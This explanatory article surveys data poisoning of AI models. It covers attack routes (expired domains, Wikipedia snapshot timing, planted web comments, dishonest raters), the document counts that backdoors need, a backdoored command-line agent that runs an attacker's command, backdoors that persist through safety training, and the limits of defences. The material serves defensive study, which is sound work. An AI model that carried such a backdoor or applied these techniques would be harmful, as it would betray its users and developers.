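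Rubrics may allow the same amount of expert judgement to be used on more answers. Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 comparisons in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead them. With a rubric, every judge chose the better answer more often. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 36 to 75 per cent, and GPT-4o-Mini's from 37 to 64. There were only 50 comparisons for each kind of distraction, but the gains were large and consistent. Someone who knows the subject well still has to write the rubric.

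### Does scarcity limit progress?

The estimates suggest that AI training had left much public text unused by January 2025, when Elon Musk said it had used up practically all human knowledge during the previous year (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). Meta's Llama 3, which had one of the largest disclosed datasets of 2024, used 15 trillion tokens, about a seventh of the 100 trillion distinct, usable tokens in the rough calculation above.

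Models also continued to improve despite a shortage of fresh web text, at least in mathematics and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's 2025 report, larger training runs had so far brought little improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help. A reader commenting on willdepue's essay now credits AI with real progress on the unit-distance problem, an open question about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. In the essay, willdepue describes OpenAI as well ahead in mathematics and Anthropic as well ahead in cybersecurity.

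Reinforcement learning can reduce the need for human-written data. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 model needed only tens of millions of tokens of human-written, checkable problems for its reasoning training, from which it generated trillions of tokens of its own attempts. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model even invents its own coding problems, and a program checks them. Machine-written text is also plentiful. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, but training on such text without checks can make later models worse.

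But willdepue draws the opposite conclusion from the same progress, arguing that the gains in mathematics and cybersecurity came largely from collecting data for those fields. Models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks, the essay argues, if developers had equally good data for them. The essay includes no experiment to support this, and mathematics and software also have the advantage that work in them is easy to check automatically. Much of what accountants or nurses know has also never been written down.

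Some training data does not exist yet. Epoch AI notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended on existing databases of structures that scientists had determined by experiment. To extend such predictions to other kinds of molecule, researchers will need similar databases, and much of that data will have to come from new laboratory work.

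## How can an attacker change a model through its training data?

Developers need so much text that they collect it from websites where strangers can write and buy more from people they may never meet. An attacker can use either route for data poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the training program or the weights, because gradient descent processes a planted document like any other.

### What attackers aim for

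Some attacks make the whole model worse. A spammer who reports thousands of ordinary emails as spam could make a filter so unreliable that people switch it off. Other attacks change the output only for inputs the attacker chooses. The spammer could plant examples that make one fake supplier look legitimate, so that the filter accepts its mail but stays accurate on everything else.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a spam filter with a backdoor might let through any message containing a certain odd phrase and otherwise work normally. Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because the emails held out for testing almost never contain the phrase. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of trials in which the intended behaviour appears.

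When the aim is to degrade a model, the damage depends on the share of the data that the attacker controls. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted known shares of the pretraining data of small language models and tested them on clean text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The relative damage at a poisoned share ε is

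$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1$$

A simple argument predicts that this damage grows with the square of ε. Take a model with one weight, w, whose loss on clean data is lowest at w₀ and rises as h(w − w₀)²/2 on either side. Suppose the poisoned data have a constant gradient g. Training on the mixture stops where the two gradients cancel:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,h\,(w - w_0) + \varepsilon g = 0$$

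For small ε, the weight has then moved by about εg/h and the clean loss has risen by ε²g²/(2h), so half as much poison raises the clean loss by a quarter as much. Halder and colleagues prove a general version of this for smooth losses with a well-defined minimum.

Their experiments did not follow the rule. The damage fitted a power law, Cεᵃ, in which the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They offer an explanation based on a simplified regression problem in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of these examples loses some of that information, but not limiting it gives the poison more influence. For one setting of the regression problem, the exponent is 1.5 if data are plentiful relative to the number of weights, and 2/3 if data and weights grow in proportion. Cutting the poison a hundredfold would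 cut the damage 1,000-fold in the first case but only about 22-fold in the second. It is still a hypothesis that language models behave like this regression problem.

### Where outsiders can reach the data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could actually do this. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired one can put different pictures at the listed addresses. In each of the ten such datasets the team studied, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02 and 0.79 per cent of the images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

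According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier experiments had shown that altering 0.001 per cent of the training data could be enough to cause some backdoors and targeted errors. But some of those experiments let the attacker change both pictures and captions, while someone who buys a web domain controls only the pictures hosted there.

Carlini and colleagues also found a weakness in datasets built from Wikipedia. Its editors undo vandalism within minutes on average, but many developers train on periodic snapshots of the site. The snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order, so a malicious edit made just before an article's turn can stay in the snapshot after editors have removed it from the live page. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate from this work that an attacker could alter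 up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27 per cent of the open pretraining corpus Dolma. The share would be far smaller in some newer datasets. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus for Olmo 3, so altering 6.5 per cent of its articles would affect roughly 0.004 per cent of the corpus's documents.

The rest of the web is much larger, and parts of it let visitors post text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of those pages. The program that turns web pages into plain text kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting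 documents passed Olmo 3's filters. Multiplying the three gives the chance for a randomly chosen page:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

That is 0.13 per cent, about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training set. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2 per cent of the time, so the filters barely distinguished planted comments from real ones. The true chance of success may be lower, because Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and could not account for all of sites' protections against automated comments. Other developers' filters may remove more or less than Olmo 3's.

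Post-training data is harder for the public to reach, but fewer people produce it. Developers often get instruction examples from outside contractors, and Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, although researchers have studied this route less. A dishonest rater can also corrupt preference ratings by marking the worse of two answers as better, and a reward model trained on those ratings will give high scores to the wrong behaviour. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed experimentally that poisoned ratings can plant a backdoor in a language model. Where developers take preferences from public votes, such as upvotes on Reddit, an attacker could influence the ratings without being hired.

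### How many documents does a backdoor need?

Until 2025, studies of pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. For Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens, that would be 5.9 billion tokens, or several million documents. This assumption makes the attack look harder as datasets grow. Souly and colleagues tested whether the amount of data an attacker needs does grow with the dataset.

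They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 20 tokens of text per weight, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The two smaller sizes also trained on half and on double the usual amount of text, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. That made eight combinations of model and dataset, each with three quantities of poison, and the team trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, a smaller and smaller share of the larger datasets:

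| Model size | Training tokens (20 per weight) | Share taken up by 250 planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The team tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger. By the end of training with 250 planted documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200 at every size, and an increase of 50 already indicated visibly degraded text. In charts published by Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four sizes.

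One likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. When an attacker tries to make a model worse at everything, training on every clean document helps undo the damage. But clean documents give the model little information about what should follow a phrase they do not contain, so adding more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

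The same pattern appeared with a different behaviour, switching from English to German. The team resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack took more examples when many of them fell in the same training step, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

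Supervised fine-tuning required even fewer poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. For each dataset, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent. A formula fitted to these results implies that a hundredfold increase in the dataset raises the number needed by only about five, though the team warns that other formulas might fit as well. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Of the team's results, these matter most for contractors, who may supply only a few hundred examples but do so during fine-tuning.

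The pretraining result has two limits. The planted behaviour was harmless, chosen because researchers can measure it without further training. The team also did not put the 72 models through post-training, so it is unclear whether the backdoor would have survived into a finished product. In a small test on the language-switching models, the trigger almost never worked in Pythia after further training on up to 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and about 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent. But that training targeted the planted behaviour, and a real developer would not know which behaviour to target.

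### A backdoor that survived post-training

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make their command-line agent run a command the attacker chose. They trained the agent in three sizes, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion pretraining tokens and kept the data for every later stage clean.

The team compared two triggers. The more effective one is text that can occur in a user's own request, while the other is an unusual string that the attacker must place somewhere the agent will read it. For each trigger, they gave the finished agents about 1,000 requests and 32 attempts at each. They counted a request as a success for the attacker if at least one attempt contained the command.

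| Model size | More effective trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts | Range over three training runs | More effective trigger, single attempt | Other trigger, at least 1 of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes sense for a deployed agent, since the trigger may come up many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. It also makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. For the middle model, if every attempt had the same 10.9 per cent chance of producing the command, the command would have appeared at least once for about 97 per cent of requests (1 − 0.891³²). The actual figure was 51.9 per cent, because successes clustered in certain requests and training runs.

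Post-training did not remove the backdoor, and the first stage of post-training made the backdoor much more visible. In the 4-billion-weight model, the attack's success rate with the more effective trigger rose from 30.2 per cent after pretraining to 92.0 per cent after training on instruction examples, then stayed almost level. Hu and colleagues explain that a model that has only been pretrained has not yet learned to respond in the agent's format, so it cannot reliably act on the planted association.

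Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On a test of command-line skill after all stages, the poisoned models picked the right first word of the command 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the clean model. The poisoned models never produced the attacker's command on that test, and they did so in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts on versions of the attack requests without the trigger.

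The attack's success depended heavily on how the team wrote the documents, so the number of documents alone is a poor guide to their effect. A different style of document, at the same 0.1 per cent, succeeded only 3.2 per cent of the time with the more effective trigger at 4 billion weights and 0.0 per cent with the other.

Graf and colleagues found that post-training mostly removed another kind of poison. They planted texts that favoured one company over a rival, again at up to 0.1 per cent of tokens, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to statements that favoured the chosen company. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, this share was 71.5 per cent after pretraining, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After training on clean instruction examples, the shares were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. About 40 per cent of the effect survived in the smallest model, which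 had 65 million weights, but less than 15 per cent survived in the two largest.

Larger models kept less of the poison in one study and more in the other, perhaps because the studies planted different behaviours. Clean instruction examples contain many opinions and comparisons, so they could weaken a planted preference, but they are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. The two studies also used different models, documents and measures of success, and Graf and colleagues trained no model larger than 1.3 billion weights. Either trend may not hold for commercial models, which are many times larger.

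### Is the number of documents constant?

The two backdoor studies used very different amounts of poison for their main results. Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents, or about 420,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues planted 100 million tokens (0.1 per cent of 100 billion), about 240 times as many. Their documents were also shorter, at around 200 tokens each instead of 1,680, so they planted roughly half a million documents.

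Hu and colleagues also tried a much lower poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent, which is 500,000 tokens in 2,500 short documents. In a single run on a model with 4 billion weights, using the less effective trigger, the post-trained agent took the harmful action on 1.4 per cent of requests with the trigger and none without it. In the earlier study, a similar amount of text, 420,000 tokens, reliably made a freshly pretrained model produce gibberish.

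Further single runs varied the number of documents and gave each model a dataset in proportion to its size. These are the final success rates with the less effective trigger, again counting at least one success in 32 attempts:

| Planted documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
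| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the more effective trigger, the result was 0.0 per cent for 250 documents at all three sizes and for 2,500 documents at the two sizes tested. So the figure of 250 does not apply to this behaviour, at least with these documents and after this post-training.

That does not rule out a constant number, which could be higher for a more complex behaviour. If the number is constant, each row of the table should show similar rates across the three models. The rates in the row for 50,000 documents range from 0.6 to 20.8 per cent with no clear trend, but chance differences between runs are large. At 0.1 per cent poison, three runs of the 4-billion-weight model that differed only in their random starting point ended between 3.8 and 20.0 per cent.

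The main experiment doesn't show whether an attacker has to plant more documents as the dataset grows, either. Models of all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and share of planted documents were the same for each. Larger models were more vulnerable to a given number of planted documents. To test the effect of dataset size, researchers would have to plant the same documents in datasets of different sizes, put every model through post-training, and repeat each run several times.

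Hu and colleagues write that Souly and colleagues had already shown that poisoning survives post-training, but Souly and colleagues say explicitly that they did not assess this under realistic conditions. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer.

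### Attempts outside the laboratory

In all these experiments, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves or simulated its arrival. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset in 2023. People have since made several public attempts, but there appears to be no public evidence that the best-known ones (Nightshade, the Pravda network and Poison Fountain) have changed a deployed model through its training. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because most developers do not disclose their data and a successful backdoor would not show up in ordinary tests.

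Nightshade is a free program that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024 for artists who object to unlicensed training. It alters pictures in ways that people barely notice. An image generator trained on many of these pictures learns to associate a word with the wrong thing, so a request for a dog might produce a cat. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt the images that Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator, produced of one subject. People downloaded Nightshade about 250,000 times in its first five days, but that count doesn't measure how many altered pictures reached a training set or got past its filters.

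The Pravda network is a group of well over a hundred websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages, putting out millions of articles a year. Few people read the sites, which led some researchers to suspect that they are really meant for the crawlers that collect text for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers.

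These answers do not show that the network changed any model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles directly, which suggests that at least some of the claims came from live searches. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested four chatbots later that year and found false claims in only 5 per cent of answers and references to the network in 8 per cent. Most of those references were in answers to questions about which reliable sources had published little. To detect an effect of training, researchers would have to switch off web search and compare the model with one trained without the network's pages, which only the developer could do.

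Poison Fountain, which *The Register* reported on in January 2026, is a public campaign to damage language models. Its anonymous organisers, who say they work for American AI companies, ask website owners to help feed crawlers faulty material, including code with subtle errors. They cite the finding about 250 documents as a reason to expect success. But that experiment trained models to respond to one specific trigger. When faulty code has no trigger, all the correct code in the dataset counteracts it, so the share of poisoned data probably matters much more. The campaign has published no measurement of its effect on any model.

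## How well can an external dataset be protected?

A developer can check where data came from, filter out suspicious items, train in a way that limits the influence of any one item, train further on clean data, or test the finished model. Each defence stops some attacks, but an attacker who gets a few hundred ordinary-looking documents into a corpus of billions has a fair chance of evading all of them.

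### Records of origin

The publisher of a list of web pictures can store a cryptographic hash of each picture, which is a short code computed from the file. Changing a single character of the file changes the code completely, and there is no known practical way to build a second file with the same code. A developer who downloads the pictures can recompute the hashes and discard any picture that doesn't match, so someone who buys an expired domain can't swap the pictures unnoticed. The check also discards pictures that a website has resized for harmless reasons, so the dataset shrinks over time.

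Hashes are among the main recommendations in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends the guidance to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* also recommends digital signatures, which prove who approved a version of a file, and a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the developer can use the log to find everything that contractor supplied and retrain without it.

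None of these measures checks whether the data is sound, so a dishonest contractor can sign a poisoned example. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) points out in a companion guide that a hash only shows that a file matches its source, so data poisoned before publication still passes.

Ordinary web pages are even harder to protect, because no one has approved an original version to compare them with, and legitimate pages change all the time. The NSA suggests relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. But much useful text appears on only one site, and a rule that only counted sites would accept the Pravda network's claims, which appear on well over a hundred. For Wikipedia, the NSA recommends taking snapshots of articles in random order, or holding edits back until someone has reviewed them, but acknowledges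 that this works only if the reviewers recognise a malicious edit. It advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

The NSA and six other foreign agencies have since co-signed an update to the Australian guide. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the additions include advice to quarantine outside data and test it before use. That is sensible, but how well it protects against poisoning depends on what the tests can detect.

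### Filtering

Filters rely on poisoned items looking different from clean ones. Some do, such as the documents that taught models to produce gibberish. Those documents contained hundreds of random tokens, and a program that measures perplexity would probably flag them. A planted comment in plain English is much harder to detect. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, Olmo 3's filters removed planted comments barely more often than real ones.

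If a dedicated poison filter wrongly flagged just 0.1 per cent of clean documents, running it on the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would flag 9.7 million clean documents, along with at most a few hundred planted ones. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take one person about 40 working years. The developer could instead delete everything flagged without reading it and lose only a thousandth of the corpus, so false alarms are tolerable and missed poisoned documents are the bigger problem.

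If a filter removes a share r of the planted documents, an attacker who needs N of them in the training set has to plant

$$\frac{N}{1-r}$$

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough for the attack to work and 100 were not. A filter that caught 60 per cent would therefore defeat an attacker who planted 250 documents, but not one who planted 625, leaving 250 in place. A filter that caught 90 per cent would raise the number the attacker needed to plant to 2,500. For someone posting comments on random web pages, at the rates Graf and colleagues estimated, that would mean trying about 1.9 million pages instead of 190,000. This is a real obstacle, but a program can post the comments, and the developer has no list of the planted documents from which to measure the share its filter catches.

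Filtering can also fail completely. In 2025 work cited by Souly and colleagues, Wassim Bouaziz and colleagues made a language model learn a chosen response to a chosen prompt without either appearing in the training text, so a filter that searched for them would find nothing.

The NSA calls the filtering of web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and says it is impractical to prescribe precise methods. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. That should help against attacks meant to degrade a model's general performance, but it is poor advice against backdoors, whose success depends much less on the amount of clean data.

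### Partition voting

Instead of looking for the poison, a developer can limit how much any item is able to do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method that comes with a mathematical guarantee:

1. A program computes a number from the content of each training item and uses it to assign the item to one of k partitions.
2. The developer trains k separate models, each on one partition only.
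3. Each model classifies a new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing an item changes one partition, so it changes one model and at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then, ties aside, the result can't change as long as the number of insertions and removals is no more than

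$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email, with 620 for "spam", 300 for "wanted" and 80 for "unsure". The lead is 320, so the answer survives any 160 insertions or removals, but only 80 alterations. Changing an item's content can move it to another partition, so one alteration may affect both the model that lost the old version and the model that gained the new one. If the attacker can change only labels, and the developer assigns items to partitions without looking at the labels, each change affects one model and the limit is again 160.

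The guarantee holds for any poison, including kinds not yet invented, and it covers backdoors as long as the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, so the answer may still be wrong. It also applies to one input at a time, so an attacker may be able to change a different answer with the same number of items.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because each model sees so little of it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi trained 1,200 models on about 50 pictures each. The models averaged 77.0 per cent accuracy, and their vote reached 95.9 per cent. For half of the test pictures, the vote was correct and would have stayed correct even if 448 training pictures had been inserted or removed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that are harder to classify, the vote of 50 models reached 70.2 per cent, and the corresponding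 number of insertions or removals was only nine. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 44.5 per cent.

If the attacker can change only labels, the developer can do much better, because all the models can share what they learn from the unlabelled pictures and only the labels need partitioning. With this method, 1,000 models reached 89.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and half the answers were correct and would have stayed correct if 392 labels had been changed. But the method assumes that every picture is clean. Fine-tuning all the voting models from one downloaded language model would create a similar weakness, since a backdoor in that model could affect every vote.

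Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the method on 1.28 million reduced-size ImageNet photographs, a larger dataset than earlier tests of guaranteed defences had used. They made each model narrower to save computation. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width, so k models that are each √k times narrower should together need about as much computation as one full-width model.

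| Models | First answer correct | Correct class among top 100 | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures | Most insertions or removals any answer could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 97.0% | 5.3 hours | 14 seconds | 0 |
| 3 | 35.9% | 92.7% | 3.7 hours | 27 seconds | 1 |
| 7 | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3.0 hours | 45 seconds | 3 |
| 16 | 18.3% | 83.2% | 2.9 hours | 78 seconds | 8 |

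Training became faster, but classifying pictures took almost six times as long with 16 models, partly because the final layer, with its 1,000 classes, doesn't shrink as quickly as the rest. The loss of accuracy is a more serious problem. With 16 models, the developer loses about two-thirds of the correct first answers in exchange for protection against at most eight items. The method does better on easier questions, such as whether the right class is in the top 100. A spam filter with two classes and millions of emails is a much more promising case than ImageNet.

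Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data looks impractical for language-model pretraining. A guarantee against 250 planted documents needs a lead of 500 votes. If a developer split Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens among 1,000 models to make such a lead possible, each would get 5.9 billion tokens, enough for a network of about 300 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. The developer would have 1,000 very small language models instead of one with 7 billion weights. The models would also have to vote on every token of an answer, and changing a single token can change the rest of the text.

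Such a committee might in practice resist far more than 250 documents. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which one planted document is enough to capture a model, but in the gibberish experiments even 100 documents in one model's training data were too few. If that held for each small model, an attacker whose documents spread evenly over 1,000 partitions would need more than 100,000 of them. Voting would then remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that the number of documents needed doesn't grow with the corpus. This estimate extrapolates from models at least twice the size of those in the committee, and the loss of ability would remain.

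*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee that voting provides by using each item to train several models according to a fixed plan. There may be little room for further improvement, though. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if a learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned items in a dataset of N. If the conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of that limit.

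The conjecture suggests why rare knowledge is so hard to protect. If a fact appears on 30 pages of a corpus, a learner needs about a thirtieth of the corpus to see it even once, so N/n is about 30, however large the corpus is. If an attacker can plant more pages than that on the same subject, it may be impossible to defend against them using the training data alone.

### Further training on clean data

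A developer who suspects that a model was trained on poisoned data can continue training it on data from a trusted source and hope that it loses the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues tried this with the backdoor that made Pythia switch from English to German. They planted it with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and each version worked almost every time before the clean training began. Over at least 1,700 further steps on clean text, the success rate fell slowly, and at different speeds for the three mixtures. One version weakened faster than another at first but worked more often than the other after 3,000 steps.

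In another test, the team trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-step pretraining run, then finished the run with almost 1,000 clean steps. The backdoor still worked some of the time. Each doubling of the clean training lowered its success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Just after the poisoning, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Clean training soon stopped this, which made the backdoor harder to discover by accident while it was still partly active.

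Fine-tuning gave a better result. When the team put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama 3.1 8B's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to almost zero. When the team spread the poisoned examples through the dataset, adding clean ones made little difference. Clean data seems to help mainly when it comes after all the poisoned examples, so the developer needs a final batch that is known to be clean, and that still requires checking data.

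Even a clean final batch may not remove a backdoor. In 2024 experiments cited by Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors planted in pretraining to make a model produce gibberish survived both instruction examples and preference training, while those meant to make it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. The same year, Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors planted by fine-tuning persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models. In the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues built, clean instruction examples strengthened the backdoor.

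### Testing the finished model

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing a model's performance before use and periodically afterwards, against reference data that nobody has tampered with. This can reveal general damage, but it won't detect a backdoor unless the test includes the backdoor's trigger. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 4,000 years.

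Researchers have therefore looked for quicker methods. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that defences applied after training generally assume access to the model's weights and a small set of clean data. A customer who uses a model over the internet has no access to its weights. Souly and colleagues describe several of the methods and their weaknesses:

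- A program can scan incoming text for odd words that might be triggers. Real text is full of odd words, so it raises false alarms, and it would miss a trigger made of ordinary language, like the more effective one in the command-line study.
- Rewording the input may break a trigger that depends on exact wording, but not one that depends on meaning.
- Fine-tuning on harmless examples, sometimes after deleting suspicious neurons, can be ineffective in large models.
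- Some methods work backwards from the weights to reconstruct likely triggers, or train a classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. A classifier of this kind may not recognise a backdoor unlike those it has seen.

Besides these engineering weaknesses, there is a theoretical limit to detecting tampering. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no test can find in a feasible amount of time.

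Their first construction works for any classifier. For example, a company that trains a loan-approval model for a bank could hide a signature checker inside it. The model normally judges an application as a clean model would. But if the last few digits of the application's numbers form a valid digital signature of the rest, the model approves the loan. Only the company has the secret key, so only it can make such an application. The bank could submit any number of applications without finding one that the backdoored model treats differently from a clean one. Like much of internet security, the proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures. It also assumes that the bank can only query the model. An expert who examined the network itself might notice the checker.

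The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker draws these numbers from a special distribution that looks random to anyone without a secret key. Telling the difference would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, and that is related to the problems behind some quantum-resistant encryption. The team gave a similar construction for another small network under a different assumption, but gave no such proof for large language models.

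In both constructions the attacker runs the training. Someone who only posts documents on the web controls neither the network's design nor its random numbers, so the theorem does not show that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. It matters most to organisations that get their models from someone else. The NSA advises them to ask for a certificate that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. In the second construction, such a certificate could be true of a backdoored model, because the attacker does not change the data. The customer would be safer repeating the training with its own random numbers, but for a large language model that costs as much as the original training.

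## What has self-play achieved in games, and does it hold against hostile opponents?

In some games, a program doesn't need data that people produced, because it can learn from the results of playing against itself. The best-known example is Go, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

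### How AlphaGo Zero learned

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. As DeepMind (2017) explains, versions up to then had first trained on thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, introduced a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that used no human games. It started with random moves and repeated four steps:

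1. A neural network takes a board position and produces a probability p_a for each possible move a, and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win.
2. A tree search uses these numbers to look ahead and find better moves.
3. The program plays a move that the search favours, and continues in this way for both sides until the game ends.
4. The network trains on positions from recent games, using the search results and the winner as labels.

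The search runs 1,600 trials before each move. In a trial, it follows a line of play from the current position, and at each position it picks the move with the highest score:

$$Q_a + k\,p_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

Q_a is the average value of the positions that move a has led to so far, N_a is the number of times the search has tried that move, N is the total for all moves, and k is a constant. The search first tries the moves that the network rates highly. The second term shrinks as a move gets more trials, so a move that keeps leading to bad positions loses its priority. At the end of the search, π_a is the share of trials that went to move a.

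The network then trains to reduce this loss, in which θ stands for all its weights:

$$(z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and the last term discourages large weights. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of 0.1, but the search used half its trials on that move. Then π_a is 0.5, and training raises p_a towards 0.5. If the network valued the position at 0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers that value.

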